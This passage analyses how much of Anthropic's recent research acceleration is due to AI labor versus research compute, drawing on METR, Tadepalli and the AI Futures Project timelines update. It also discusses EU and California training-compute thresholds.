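Cotra assumes a recipe speedup of two to three times, allowing for other causes, and gets a labor speedup of four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Such a figure is demanding. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold speedup means the company would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange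 for every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

The last row uses the upper end of the 80–90% that Mertens and colleagues credited to compute. If recipes contributed only 10% of normal progress at Anthropic, AI would have had to speed up researchers far more than they report to double the pace. METR's explanation therefore fits much better if recipes contributed a large share, although the two studies cover different companies and periods.

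### Research compute as a rival explanation

METR's statement about training compute leaves research compute open. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, because otherwise they cannot test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a model from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

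software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labor by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, labor raises progress by a factor of K^0.55 and compute raises it by a factor of K^0.45. AI labor therefore accounts for 55% of the joint gain. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% comes from whatever other factors METR had in mind.

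The calculation assumes that Anthropic increased research compute in this proportion. Its total spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, but that includes compute for serving customers. Research compute could also explain an acceleration by itself only if it started to grow faster than before, either because spending sped up or because the company moved chips from other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, but a single snapshot cannot show when research compute started to grow faster.

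Rising chip costs would also weaken the argument. The more Anthropic had to pay or give up for each extra chip, the less it would have expanded research compute, and the larger AI's share would be. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if this cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

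METR and Tadepalli could both be right about the past. If Anthropic expanded research compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI neither increase would have happened, and AI caused the whole 80%. The difference matters if research compute can no longer grow faster than it used to. Progress would then run at about 1.7 to 1.8 times the old pace on METR's figure, but about 1.4 times on Tadepalli's. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would be more effective regulation than METR's attribution implies.

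### How far the AI Futures forecast rests on METR

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its timelines five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They call METR's report the "single biggest source" of the change.

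Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They now derive a speedup of 1.7 from METR's figures, which matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Their update reports results from several methods.

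| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
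| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date depends on METR's attribution. The old model gave very little probability to a speedup of 1.7, so keeping only the futures that match it leaves a small and extreme part of the model's range. If AI labor accounts for a speedup of only 1.4 and research compute for the rest, the matching futures would have less automation and probably later dates. Adding a second condition, a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, also moved the model's forecast later.

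The last two methods don't need METR's estimate and still give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. A lower share for AI would therefore weaken the forecast for 2027 but wouldn't justify returning to the one from August, when Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of such a system before 2029. However, both methods use Anthropic's own reports, so they are not fully independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

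### Legal thresholds set in training compute

How well a law can identify powerful models by their training compute also depends on how recipes improve. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train. If recipes cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year at every scale, then after five years a model just under a fixed threshold will match one that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. If two-thirds of that gain appears only in larger runs, the factor is about 6. Forethought applies this reasoning to a proposed international agreement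 that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. The agreement would also ban research into better algorithms, because its drafters expect the compute needed to fall threefold each year. If most gains depend on scale, the cap would stay effective for longer and the ban would be less necessary.
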